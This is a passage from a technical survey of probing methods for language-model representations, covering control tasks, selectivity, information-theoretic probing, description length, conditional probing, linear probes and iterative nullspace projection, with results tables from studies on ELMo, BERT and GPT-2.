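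In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) applied the idea to whole sentences, using the ten probing tasks of Conneau and colleagues. They kept trained word embeddings but combined them into sentence vectors with random weights. Their simplest encoder multiplies each embedding by a random matrix and pools the results, so it ignores word order. Another is an echo state network, a recurrent network with random weights scaled so that the influence of earlier words fades. They compared these random encoders with two trained ones, InferSent and SkipThought.

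| Accuracy (%) | Random projection | Echo state network | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Number of the subject | 81.5 | 82.3 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Which word the sentence contains | 97.1 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 49.8 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| Two clauses in reverse order | 54.1 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 68.9 |

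InferSent beats a random projection by half a point on tense, so most of the information about tense comes from the word embeddings, and a random matrix preserves it. Tasks that depend on word order are better evidence of what training adds. On these, the random projection scores close to chance and SkipThought scores clearly higher, although InferSent scores below the echo state network at detecting swapped words.

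### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang left the representation alone and changed the task. For every word type in the vocabulary they drew a label at random, and every occurrence of that word then kept the label, whatever the context. Here is such a control task for a vocabulary of five words:

| Word | Part of speech | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | noun |
| dog | noun | verb |
| cat | noun | determiner |
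| barks | verb | determiner |
| sleeps | verb | noun |

"The dog barks" and "the cat sleeps" have the same sequence of parts of speech, but the control task labels them differently (noun, verb, determiner for the first and noun, determiner, noun for the second). If the vectors of "dog" and "cat" are similar because both are nouns, a probe that learns the part of speech of one has little more to learn to label the other. The similarity doesn't help with the control labels, which the probe has to memorize word by word. It can only guess the control label of a new word such as "fox", so the best possible score is roughly the share of test words that also occur in training.

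"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) draws its random labels from the 45 part-of-speech tags of the Penn Treebank, choosing common tags more often, as in the corpus. It also includes a control for dependency edges, where the linguistic task is to find the position of each word's head. In the control version, each word type follows one of three rules, drawn at random: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

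Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the linguistic task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

The results below are for ELMo's first layer, with default probe settings. The bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scores each possible head of a word by multiplying the two words' vectors with one learned matrix.

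| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity | Dependency edges | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | | | |
| Bilinear | | | | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

Adding a hidden layer to the linear part-of-speech probe raises its accuracy by 0.1 points and its accuracy on the control task's arbitrary labels by 21.6 points. Part-of-speech accuracy alone would make the two probes look interchangeable. Even the linear probe gets 71.2% of the arbitrary labels right, so it can also memorize a good deal.

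The control experiment measures how well the probe can memorize when it has no alternative. On real parts of speech, the same probe may rely on the grammar in the vectors because that is easier to learn. The table therefore doesn't show that 92.8 points of accuracy are due to memorization and 4.5 to ELMo. Low selectivity makes high accuracy weak evidence about the representation, but it does not establish that the probe memorized the answers.

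Hewitt and Liang compared the probes' errors and found a hint of what the extra capacity does. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the treebank labels "Systems" as a singular proper noun. The probe with a hidden layer often labeled such words as plural proper nouns, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. They suggest that the more expressive probe detected that the word looked plural and that it was part of a name, then combined the two into a category that ELMo's vectors may not represent as such. But the probe with a hidden layer was better at the subtle distinction between adjectives and nouns before another noun, as in "rental equipment".

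### Making probes more selective

Most standard methods for reducing overfitting aim to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. Memorizing the labels of words doesn't create such a gap if the same words appear in the test set, so it is not obvious that these methods would make a probe more selective. Hewitt and Liang tried several of them.

For parts of speech, the most effective way to raise selectivity was to shrink the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10. The probe with one hidden layer still reached 97.2% accuracy, but its control accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.6%, so selectivity rose to 16.6. Training on fewer sentences also helped with parts of speech, as Zhang and Bowman's results would suggest, but it reduced accuracy too much on dependency edges. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, worked better for dependency edges. It raised the selectivity of the probe with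 one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2, while accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.5%. Stopping training early had little effect on selectivity for parts of speech.

Dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers to zero during training, was the most popular regularization method in probing studies. Researchers mostly used it on multi-layer probes, but at a rate of 0.4 it slightly reduced the selectivity of both multi-layer part-of-speech probes, from 4.5 to 4.1 and from 4.2 to 3.4. It helped the simpler probes. The bilinear probe's selectivity rose from 6.6 to 16.7 and its accuracy from 89.0% to 90.4%.

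Hewitt and Liang recommend linear and bilinear probes as a default because they are fairly selective without tuning. They don't rule out multi-layer probes, which remained more accurate on dependency edges in some settings even after tuning for selectivity. This suggests that ELMo encodes some syntactic information that a bilinear probe can't extract.

### Which layer is better?

Several studies had found that part of speech is easier to decode from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with selectivity, and added an untrained LSTM running on ELMo's own word embeddings. These are the results for part of speech:

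| Representation | Linear probe: accuracy | Selectivity | One hidden layer: accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer scores 0.6 points higher on accuracy, while its second layer scores 5.4 points higher on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang propose that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, which is closer to the embeddings, and that the probe uses it to predict parts of speech. A probe on the second layer has less access to word identity, so its accuracy probably depends more on something ELMo learned, even though that accuracy is barely higher than with an untrained network.

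The reversal is clear for parts of speech but not for dependency edges. For dependency edges, the bilinear probe was half a point less selective on the second layer than on the first, while the probe with one hidden layer was 2.4 points more selective on the second.

The second layer's higher selectivity for parts of speech comes entirely from a drop in control accuracy. The linear probe's control accuracy, which is its accuracy minus its selectivity, is 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second. A layer that lost information about word identity but kept the same information about parts of speech would also gain selectivity this way. So even for parts of speech, higher selectivity does not mean that the second layer contains more grammar.

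### What the control score depends on

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task, because the labels are random. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, questioned this assumption after getting contradictory results. To avoid using a separate classifier, they gave GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word to be labelled and took the model's next-token prediction as the label. They kept GPT-2's weights frozen and trained only a sequence of vectors placed before the input.

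They compared this method with two ordinary probes, on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with all its parameters reset to random values:

| Accuracy (%) | Trained: part of speech | Trained: control | Reset: part of speech | Reset: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

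Prompting learns the least on its own of the three methods when judged by the untrained model, where it labels 13.1% of the words correctly, barely above the 12.6% from always choosing the most common label. But it is also the least selective when judged by control tasks on the trained model, with 19.8 points against 24.4 and 40.8 for the other two. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it should stay the same when the representation changes. However, when Li and colleagues reset the model, control accuracy fell for all three methods, and almost to zero for prompting.

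The objection is sound, and Hewitt and Liang's own layer comparison supports it. They used identical probes on three representations and got three different control scores. To memorize a label for "dog", a probe must first identify the word from its vector, and some representations make this easier than others. Selectivity therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, though it can still help someone choose between two probes for the same layer.

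The results also indicate how much an untrained baseline depends on its details. A probe on Zhang and Bowman's random LSTM reached 93.7% on part of speech, while one on the reset GPT-2 reached 47.9%. The datasets and probes also differ, so we can't attribute the gap to the architecture alone, but how impressive an accuracy looks may depend on which random network is used for comparison.

Belinkov considers control tasks particularly suited to properties of words and finds it less clear how to apply them to properties of sentences. Unlike words, most sentences don't recur. If every sentence had its own random label, nothing a probe memorized in training would apply to the test set, and every probe would score at chance on the control task. Other researchers have proposed controls based on information theory, such as control functions and description length.

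### Properties the model does not need

Even when a probe's accuracy comes from a property encoded in the vectors and not from the probe itself, the model may not use that property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this by making a property useless to the model and checking whether a probe could still find it.

Their models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences are in the past tense. Tense is the same throughout this control dataset, so it can't help a model choose between the three answers. They trained one model on the control dataset and another on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, froze both, and probed their sentence vectors for tense, using separate sentences that vary in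 tense. They did the same with singular subjects and singular objects. To prevent the probe from memorizing words, they used different words to carry the property in its training and test data.

The probe accuracies below are for an LSTM that averages its hidden states, first with pretrained word embeddings and then with randomly initialized ones. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Pretrained, ordinary data | Pretrained, control dataset | Random start, ordinary data | Random start, control dataset |
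|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Probe accuracy was almost the same whether or not the property could help the model with its task. Pretrained embeddings raised accuracy substantially, which means that much of the information the probe finds was there before the model was trained on its task. Accuracy stayed above chance even without pretrained embeddings.

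Ravichander and colleagues labeled the control datasets using automatic rules, which agreed with the original tense labels in 89% of cases, so some variation in tense may have remained. Their artificial experiment avoids this problem. The model's task is to classify whether two strings of the letters "a" and "b" begin with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The "c" is irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect it in the model's vectors well above chance. Detection became harder when the model's hidden state was smaller, which suggests that networks with spare capacity keep information the task doesn't require.

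These experiments used only LSTMs and sums of word embeddings. They would be hard to repeat on BERT's pretraining task, because tense, number and nearly everything else that linguists annotate can help predict missing words. The results apply more directly to a model fine-tuned for a narrower task. If a probe finds information about tense in such a model, that information may be left over from pretraining.

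### Random features and linear probes

Hewitt and Liang's recommendation of linear probes has limits. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) study vision models, but part of their argument is mathematical and applies beyond them. If a network computes enough random nonlinear features of its input, a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property from them with arbitrarily small error. In their simulation, the input depends on two hidden numbers, and a linear probe on a random network recovers both almost perfectly once the network is about 100 units wide.

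They therefore also run the prediction in reverse, measuring how much of the representation's variance the property explains. Suppose a vector has 100 independent components of equal variance, and one of them is the property. A linear probe recovers the property perfectly, but the property explains only 1% of the vector's variance. In the simulation, at a width of 1,024, the probe did equally well on the random network and on one trained to output the two numbers with a penalty on large weights. The reverse score was about 0.2 for the random network and 0.99 for the trained one.

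Real networks are not wide enough for the worst case. Kutluozen and colleagues probed DINOv3, a vision transformer with vectors of 768 numbers, for the positions of people and animals in computer-generated scenes. The probe scored 0.88 on the trained model, where 1 is perfect prediction. It scored 0.33 on an untrained copy, or 0.66 when they tuned the penalty on the probe's weights. Predicting the vectors from the positions scored 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the untrained copy. Training thus added structure that random features lack, but the positions account for a small part of what the vectors encode.

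The reverse score is also an imperfect test. On two other image collections, the trained model had better probe scores but lower reverse scores than the untrained one. Kutluozen and colleagues have not tried their measures on language models. A word's part of speech would probably explain little of the variance in BERT's vectors even if BERT represents it, because the vectors have to encode much else.

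### Probes on new corpora

A probe can also learn something that merely correlates with the property in its training data. Control tasks detect only the memorization of words, so they would miss this. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict a writer's proficiency in a foreign language. They used 6,049 texts from nine corpora in seven languages, seven models with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters, and five kinds of probe. A baseline predicted proficiency from text length, sentence length and word length alone.

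The researchers measured agreement with the official levels on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When training and test texts came from the same corpora, the probes averaged 0.587 and the baseline 0.446. When an entire corpus was held out for testing, the averages were 0.379 and 0.336. The probes' lead over the baseline shrank by about 70%, from 0.141 to 0.043. The decline occurred with every probe type and model size, and the layers that had worked best no longer stood out.

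The corpora give a probe many shortcuts. Only two of the 806 Italian texts are above B1, the lower of the two intermediate levels, compared with 373 of the 488 texts in one English corpus. A probe that recognizes the language or the essay topic can therefore rule out several levels without detecting anything about proficiency. But a corpus in a new language, with different examiners, is also a severe test. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan note that the levels in some corpora are averages of several raters' scores, while those in one corpus come from the course the learner attended. Part of the loss may therefore come from inconsistent labels, which no probe could overcome.

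## Theoretical arguments about what a probe measures

Control experiments favour weak probes, because a weak probe can learn little on its own. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers should instead always use the strongest probe they can train. The two sides disagree about what a probe's score should measure.

### Entropy and mutual information

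Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a word is equally likely to be a noun or a verb, its label has an entropy of 1 bit, the equivalent of one yes-or-no question. For a label *T* in general, the entropy is

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t) \log_2 p(t).$$

Suppose that the word's representation *R* makes one of the two labels 90% likely. The remaining uncertainty, written $H(T \mid R)$, is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The representation has therefore removed 0.53 bits of uncertainty, and this amount is the mutual information between label and representation:

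$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real language, so researchers estimate them with a probe. Suppose the probe gives the more likely label a probability of 0.8 when the true probability is 0.9. Its cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label, is 0.9 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 2.32, or 0.52 bits. Subtracting this from the label's entropy of 1 bit gives an information estimate of 0.48 bits, which is 0.05 too low. Apart from sampling error, a flawed probe can only underestimate the information.

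### Why BERT cannot add information

The argument of Pimentel and colleagues has three premises:

1. Probing is an attempt to find out how much information a representation contains about a label, and mutual information is the natural measure of this.
2. BERT computes its representations from the sentence and nothing else. According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no computation on data can increase the information it holds about something else. BERT's vectors therefore hold at most as much information about a label as the sentence does.
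3. BERT never produces the same vector for two different words in context. In principle, then, one could work backwards from the vectors to the sentence. This backward step can't add information either, so the vectors must hold at least as much as the sentence.

Under this definition, the vectors therefore hold exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues call the search for syntax in such vectors "nonsensical" because the answer is known in advance. Since a flawed probe underestimates the information, the best estimate comes from the most accurate probe, however complex. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a probe's accuracy is due to the representation or to the probe having learned the task, but in these terms there is no difference between the two.

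The third premise rests on a counting argument. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences are vanishingly unlikely to share exactly the same vector, ignoring computer rounding. Later work supports this claim, including *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers contain operations that are not one-to-one, so they are invertible only for a restricted set of inputs. That is enough for the argument, which concerns only real sentences. Even if the third premise were false, BERT still could not add information, because that conclusion depends only on the first two.

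The counting argument doesn't depend on training, so it applies equally to a network with random weights. An untrained BERT would therefore score as high on mutual information as a trained one, which is a strong reason to doubt the first premise.

### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline, and proposed control functions. A control function takes the representation and discards part of its information. Theirs keeps only the identity of the word and replaces BERT's vector with a vector that is the same in every context. The gain is the information this loses:

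$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R).$$

They measured it for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. One control used fastText, a set of ordinary pretrained word embeddings. Another, called one-hot, gave each word an arbitrary vector that the probe could adjust during training. Here are some of the results, in bits:

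| Task and language | Uncertainty at the start | Left with BERT | Left with fastText | Left with one-hot | Gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| Dependency label, English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.55 |
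| Dependency label, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 2.01 | 0.05 |

For parts of speech, BERT outperformed fastText in only five of the eleven languages. For dependency labels, it did so in all eleven, by at most 12% of the initial uncertainty. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes little more syntax than a simple baseline and that part of speech is a poor probing task. The percentage understates BERT's contribution because knowing the word already removes most of the initial uncertainty. For English dependency labels, 1.00 bit of uncertainty remains with fastText, and BERT removes more than half of it.

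Some of these numbers can't be accurate measurements of mutual information. A gain can't be negative, because the control function only discards information. A fastText vector can't contain more information than the identity of its word, which a one-hot vector already encodes, yet fastText left less uncertainty than one-hot in every language. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative gains to probes with too little training data. They add that with perfect probes, the gain would depend only on how much the rest of a sentence reveals about a word's label, which is a property of the language, not of BERT. The differences between BERT, fastText and one-hot in these experiments therefore largely reflect how easily a probe can learn from each.

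### Are control functions and control tasks the same?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's question. They split a probe's cross-entropy into three parts:

$$\text{cross-entropy} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \text{probe error}.$$

In the noun-verb example, this is 1 − 0.53 + 0.05 = 0.52 bits. The loss can be low because the representation is informative or because the probe fits the task well.

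Zhu and Rudzicz compared control functions with control tasks. Selectivity is normally a difference in accuracy, but one can calculate it from cross-entropy instead. They derived the error each method makes when it approximates the information in a representation, and found that the two errors differ only by terms that don't matter for choosing a probe.

Their derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. This isn't true of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, where the word determines the label and the representation usually reveals the word. If the labels were independent, no probe could beat guessing on a control task, but even linear probes did so easily.

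The experiments also support the similarity of the two methods less strongly than Zhu and Rudzicz suggest. They trained probes with over 10,000 settings on multilingual BERT and ranked them by both methods. The rank correlations between selectivity and gain were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They call this high agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same method correlate to a similar degree, but those correlations are only between 0.06 and 0.18. It is plausible that the two methods are similar in theory, but in practice they would often select different probes.

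### The reply from ease of extraction

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encryption to explain what mutual information leaves out. An intercepted message holds as much information about the enemy's plans encrypted as decrypted, since someone with unlimited computing power could break the code. For anyone else, the decrypted text is far more useful. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, apply this idea to BERT. If every sentence had its own number, that number would have the same mutual information with any linguistic property as BERT's representation of the sentence. They accept this result and conclude that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information.

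On this view, BERT is useful because it puts information into a form that later computation can use. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and recommend that researchers define ease of extraction rigorously, though it is not obvious how to do so. For instance, the number of layers in a probe is a poor measure because a network with a single hidden layer can approximate almost any function if the layer is wide enough.

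### Minimum description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe can predict labels from representations by how much the labels can be compressed. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A probe that predicts the labels well lets her use a short code. Bob also needs the probe, so the bits needed to describe it count toward the total.

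With the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends the first few labels without compression, and both of them train the same probe on those labels. She uses it to encode the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. For *K* possible labels and *B* blocks, the first of which holds $n_1$ labels, the total length is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(\text{label}_j \mid \text{vector}_j)},$$

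where $q_b$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block *b*. Take eight words, each a noun or a verb, and two representations, A and B. The probabilities below are invented:

| Labels sent | Probability of each correct label, A | Bits, A | Probability of each correct label, B | Bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | no probe yet | 2.00 | no probe yet | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
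| 5–8 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.06 |
| Total | | 2.94 | | 6.06 |

Without a probe, the eight labels would take 8 bits to encode. Probes trained on all eight examples might be equally accurate for A and B, but A has the shorter code because its probe needed fewer examples.

The other version, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and adds them to the bits for the labels. Weights that need less precision take fewer bits. Training removes units that take more bits to describe than they save on the labels.

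Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. These are the accuracies and the online code lengths in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%), part of speech | Accuracy (%), control task | Code length, part of speech | Code length, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
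| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the embeddings, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones, because the embedding identifies the word but not which part of speech an ambiguous word has in context. The random labels are still much harder to learn, as their longer code shows. On layer 1, the variational code reduced the hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for parts of speech, but only to 272 and 260 for the control task. Hewitt and Liang had to search for a suitable probe size, whereas here training determines it.

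Code length also separates trained from untrained networks better than accuracy does. In a second set of experiments, part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% when the layers above the embeddings had random weights. The online code was 192,000 bits long for the trained network and 294,000 for the one with random weights.

The variational and online codes usually agree, but they rank ELMo's first and second layers differently on two of the seven tasks. The online code is slightly shorter on the second layer for named entities (26,000 bits against 27,000) and for relations between things (8,600 against 8,800), and accuracy is also higher on that layer. The variational code is shorter on the first layer for both tasks. Voita and Titov, however, write that the second layer is worse than the first for all seven tasks.

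*Pareto Probing* objects more generally that the number of bits needed to encode a probe's weights depends on a prior, a probability distribution over weights chosen in advance, and researchers could choose one that favours the probe they prefer. The online code avoids an explicit prior, but its length still depends on the type of probe and how the researcher trains it. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) proposes a simpler measure related to the online code, which counts the examples needed to reach a target loss.

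### Accuracy at every level of complexity

*Pareto Probing* trains many probes, compares them on accuracy and complexity separately, and keeps those that no other probe beats on both. If three probes have complexities of 1, 2 and 3 and accuracies of 80%, 90% and 88%, the third is dropped because the second is both simpler and more accurate. The remaining probes form the Pareto frontier, which shows the accuracy available at each level of complexity. The area under the frontier, called the hypervolume, is a summary score for comparing representations.

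The researchers measured complexity in several ways, including the size of a linear probe's weight matrix and the ability of a larger probe to memorize shuffled labels. If only simplicity matters, arbitrary word vectors beat BERT at part-of-speech labelling, since a very simple probe can use little more than the word's identity. When complexity was measured by matrix size, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. The one-hot result is partly an artefact, because training could adjust the one-hot vectors but the complexity penalty covered only the probe's matrix, so it missed some of the learning. That doesn't explain the result for fastText, whose vectors stayed fixed.

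The researchers blamed the task, because looking up each word's label in a dictionary already gives 86% accuracy in English. They switched to full dependency parsing, where the probe must find the head of every word. In English, BERT's hypervolume was 0.57 and fastText's was 0.40. BERT also scored clearly higher in Basque and Finnish and slightly higher in Turkish, but lower in Marathi (0.25 against 0.27). The finding that BERT adds little syntax to word embeddings therefore depends heavily on choosing easy tasks.

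### Usable information

Xu and colleagues changed the definition of information itself. They first choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that the observer may use, such as all linear probes, and then measure how much the best member of that family can reduce uncertainty:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](T)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R).$$

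The symbol "inf" stands for the lowest cross-entropy the family can reach or approach. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information.

For a smaller family of probes, computation can create usable information. Suppose a vector has two components, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is "singular" when they are the same and "plural" when they differ. The mutual information is 1 bit, but a linear probe can do no better than chance, so the usable information is 0. If the next layer adds the product of the two as a third component, a linear probe can read off the label, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. The data-processing inequality therefore does not hold for such a family, and "BERT made the plural easier to extract" has a precise meaning relative to the family chosen. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity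 via Usable Information* (2026) applies the measure to comparisons between representations.

Researchers often subtract a baseline's score from the representation's score. Hewitt and colleagues found a flaw in this. Imagine that word embeddings reduce the uncertainty about part of speech from 3.6 to 0.4 bits, and that a layer contains only the 0.3 bits needed to resolve ambiguous words. On its own the layer looks 2.9 bits worse than the embeddings, although it contains exactly what they lack. Conditional probing therefore gives both probes the baseline *B*, and only one of them the layer's vector *R*:

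$$\text{score}([B; R]) - \text{score}([B; 0]).$$

With the invented numbers, the result is 0.3 bits.

Experiments with linear probes on ELMo and RoBERTa compared conditional probing with ordinary subtraction. With subtraction, part-of-speech information in RoBERTa declined in the later layers. With conditional probing, the part-of-speech information that the embeddings lack persisted much deeper into the network, because the decline was in information the embeddings already provided. Conditioning made no difference to the results for named entities and sentiment.

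### Rankings of the same two layers

ELMo's two contextual layers are a useful test, since researchers have compared them on part of speech by most of these measures:

| Measure | Question it answers | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | What could an observer with unlimited data and computation learn? | same | same | neither |
| Selectivity, linear probe | How much better does the probe do on real labels than on arbitrary ones? | lower | higher | layer 2 |
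| Online code | How many bits do the labels cost, including the cost of learning to predict them? | 96,000 | 115,000 | layer 1 |
| Usable information minus that of the embeddings | How much more can a linear probe predict from the layer than from the embeddings? | 0.20 bits | 0.16 bits | layer 1 |
| Conditional probing | What can a linear probe learn from the layer that the embeddings don't already provide? | 0.22 bits | 0.20 bits | layer 1 |

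Selectivity is the exception because a layer scores higher on it when words are harder to identify from that layer. Subtracting the part-of-speech code length from the control code length gives the same ranking, with 419,000 bits for layer 1 and 602,000 for layer 2.

Hewitt and Liang had suggested that layer 1's higher accuracy comes from word identity. Conditional probing tests this and partly confirms it. The gap between the layers shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, but layer 1 still scores higher. A difference of 0.02 bits is close to the limit of what the method can measure. For sentiment, the conditional score on layer 1 was 0.01 bits below the subtracted one, which is impossible in theory and must be an estimation error.

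### The case for linear probes

All these measures except mutual information require choosing a type of probe, usually a linear one. *Pareto Probing* quotes Alain and Bengio's justification that a deep network has to produce a final representation that a linear classifier can use. That is a good reason to use a linear probe on the last layer of a classifier, but little reason to use one on layer 7 of BERT, whose output goes to another transformer layer. Saphra and Lopez, whom the same paper cites, object that most representations aren't trained to make information linearly separable, so there is no reason to expect that it will be.

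The argument for linear probes therefore assumes that the model also reads its own representations linearly. This is partly true by design, because an attention head begins by multiplying each vector by its query, key and value matrices, and a feed-forward network also starts with a matrix multiplication. If a linear probe can detect from a vector that a noun is plural, the next component could do so in that first step, though it then performs further computation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that a model stores features linearly from the claim that later layers access them linearly. By its calculations, a layer can store exponentially more features than it has neurons, but the next layer has only one linear readout per neuron, so it must do more than extract features one at a time.

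One response is to give the probe the same form as the model component that reads the representation. This justifies the choice of probe without assuming that all information is encoded linearly. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) used a probe with exactly the form of an attention head and extracted most of a sentence's syntax tree from BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. They left open whether the models use the trees.

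Later research has supported the premise for many features, but not for all. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, that networks represent some features as linear directions, from a strong one, that they represent all features this way. It finds evidence for the weak version and counterexamples to the strong one, and warns against generalizing from one feature to another. In the best-known counterexample, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to calculate with dates. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the circular interpretation.

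Even if the circle is real, it poses little problem for linear probes, because it lies in a plane that a linear map can pick out, and a linear classifier can separate seven points on a circle. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) therefore counts such circles as linear features with several dimensions. The paper reports no known case of a pretrained large language model in which a variable that affects the output has a truly non-linear representation, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do develop them. This is encouraging for linear probes, but researchers have mostly searched with linear tools. Allowing arbitrary non-linear tools would not solve the problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that interventions with unrestricted mappings can match any network to any algorithm, so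 they face the same problem as probes.

A linear probe's success is thus good evidence that the next layer could read a property directly, and its failure is weaker evidence that the layer could not. Neither result shows whether the model uses the property. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) first looks for a linear direction that encodes whether the next word starts with a vowel sound, then tests in a separate experiment whether the model relies on that direction to choose between "a" and "an".

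## Amnesic probing: removing a property to see whether it is used

If a model relies on part of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse when that information is removed from its representations. If they stay the same, the model probably did not need the information. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to BERT. Both inferences assume that researchers can remove a property completely and remove nothing else, and most later criticism concerns that assumption.

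### Iterative nullspace projection

The removal method came from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, who wanted to stop classifiers from basing decisions on gender or race. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) starts from a linear probe. A probe with weight matrix *W* scores a vector *x* by computing *Wx*, so it cannot detect any vector for which this product is zero. Those vectors make up the nullspace of *W*, and projecting *x* onto the nullspace removes everything the probe relied on. For a single weight vector *w* of length 1, the projection is

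$$x' = x - (x \cdot w)\,w.$$

A new probe can often still find the property along other directions, so the algorithm repeats the step:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the current vectors.
2. Project all the vectors onto the classifier's nullspace.
3. Go back to step 1, and stop when a new classifier does no better than always choosing the most common label.

Here are four invented nouns, each with a vector of two numbers. The classifier is a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap between the classes.

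| Noun | Original vector | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural A | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Plural B | (1, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Singular A | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Singular B | (−1, −4) | (0, −4) | (0, 0) |

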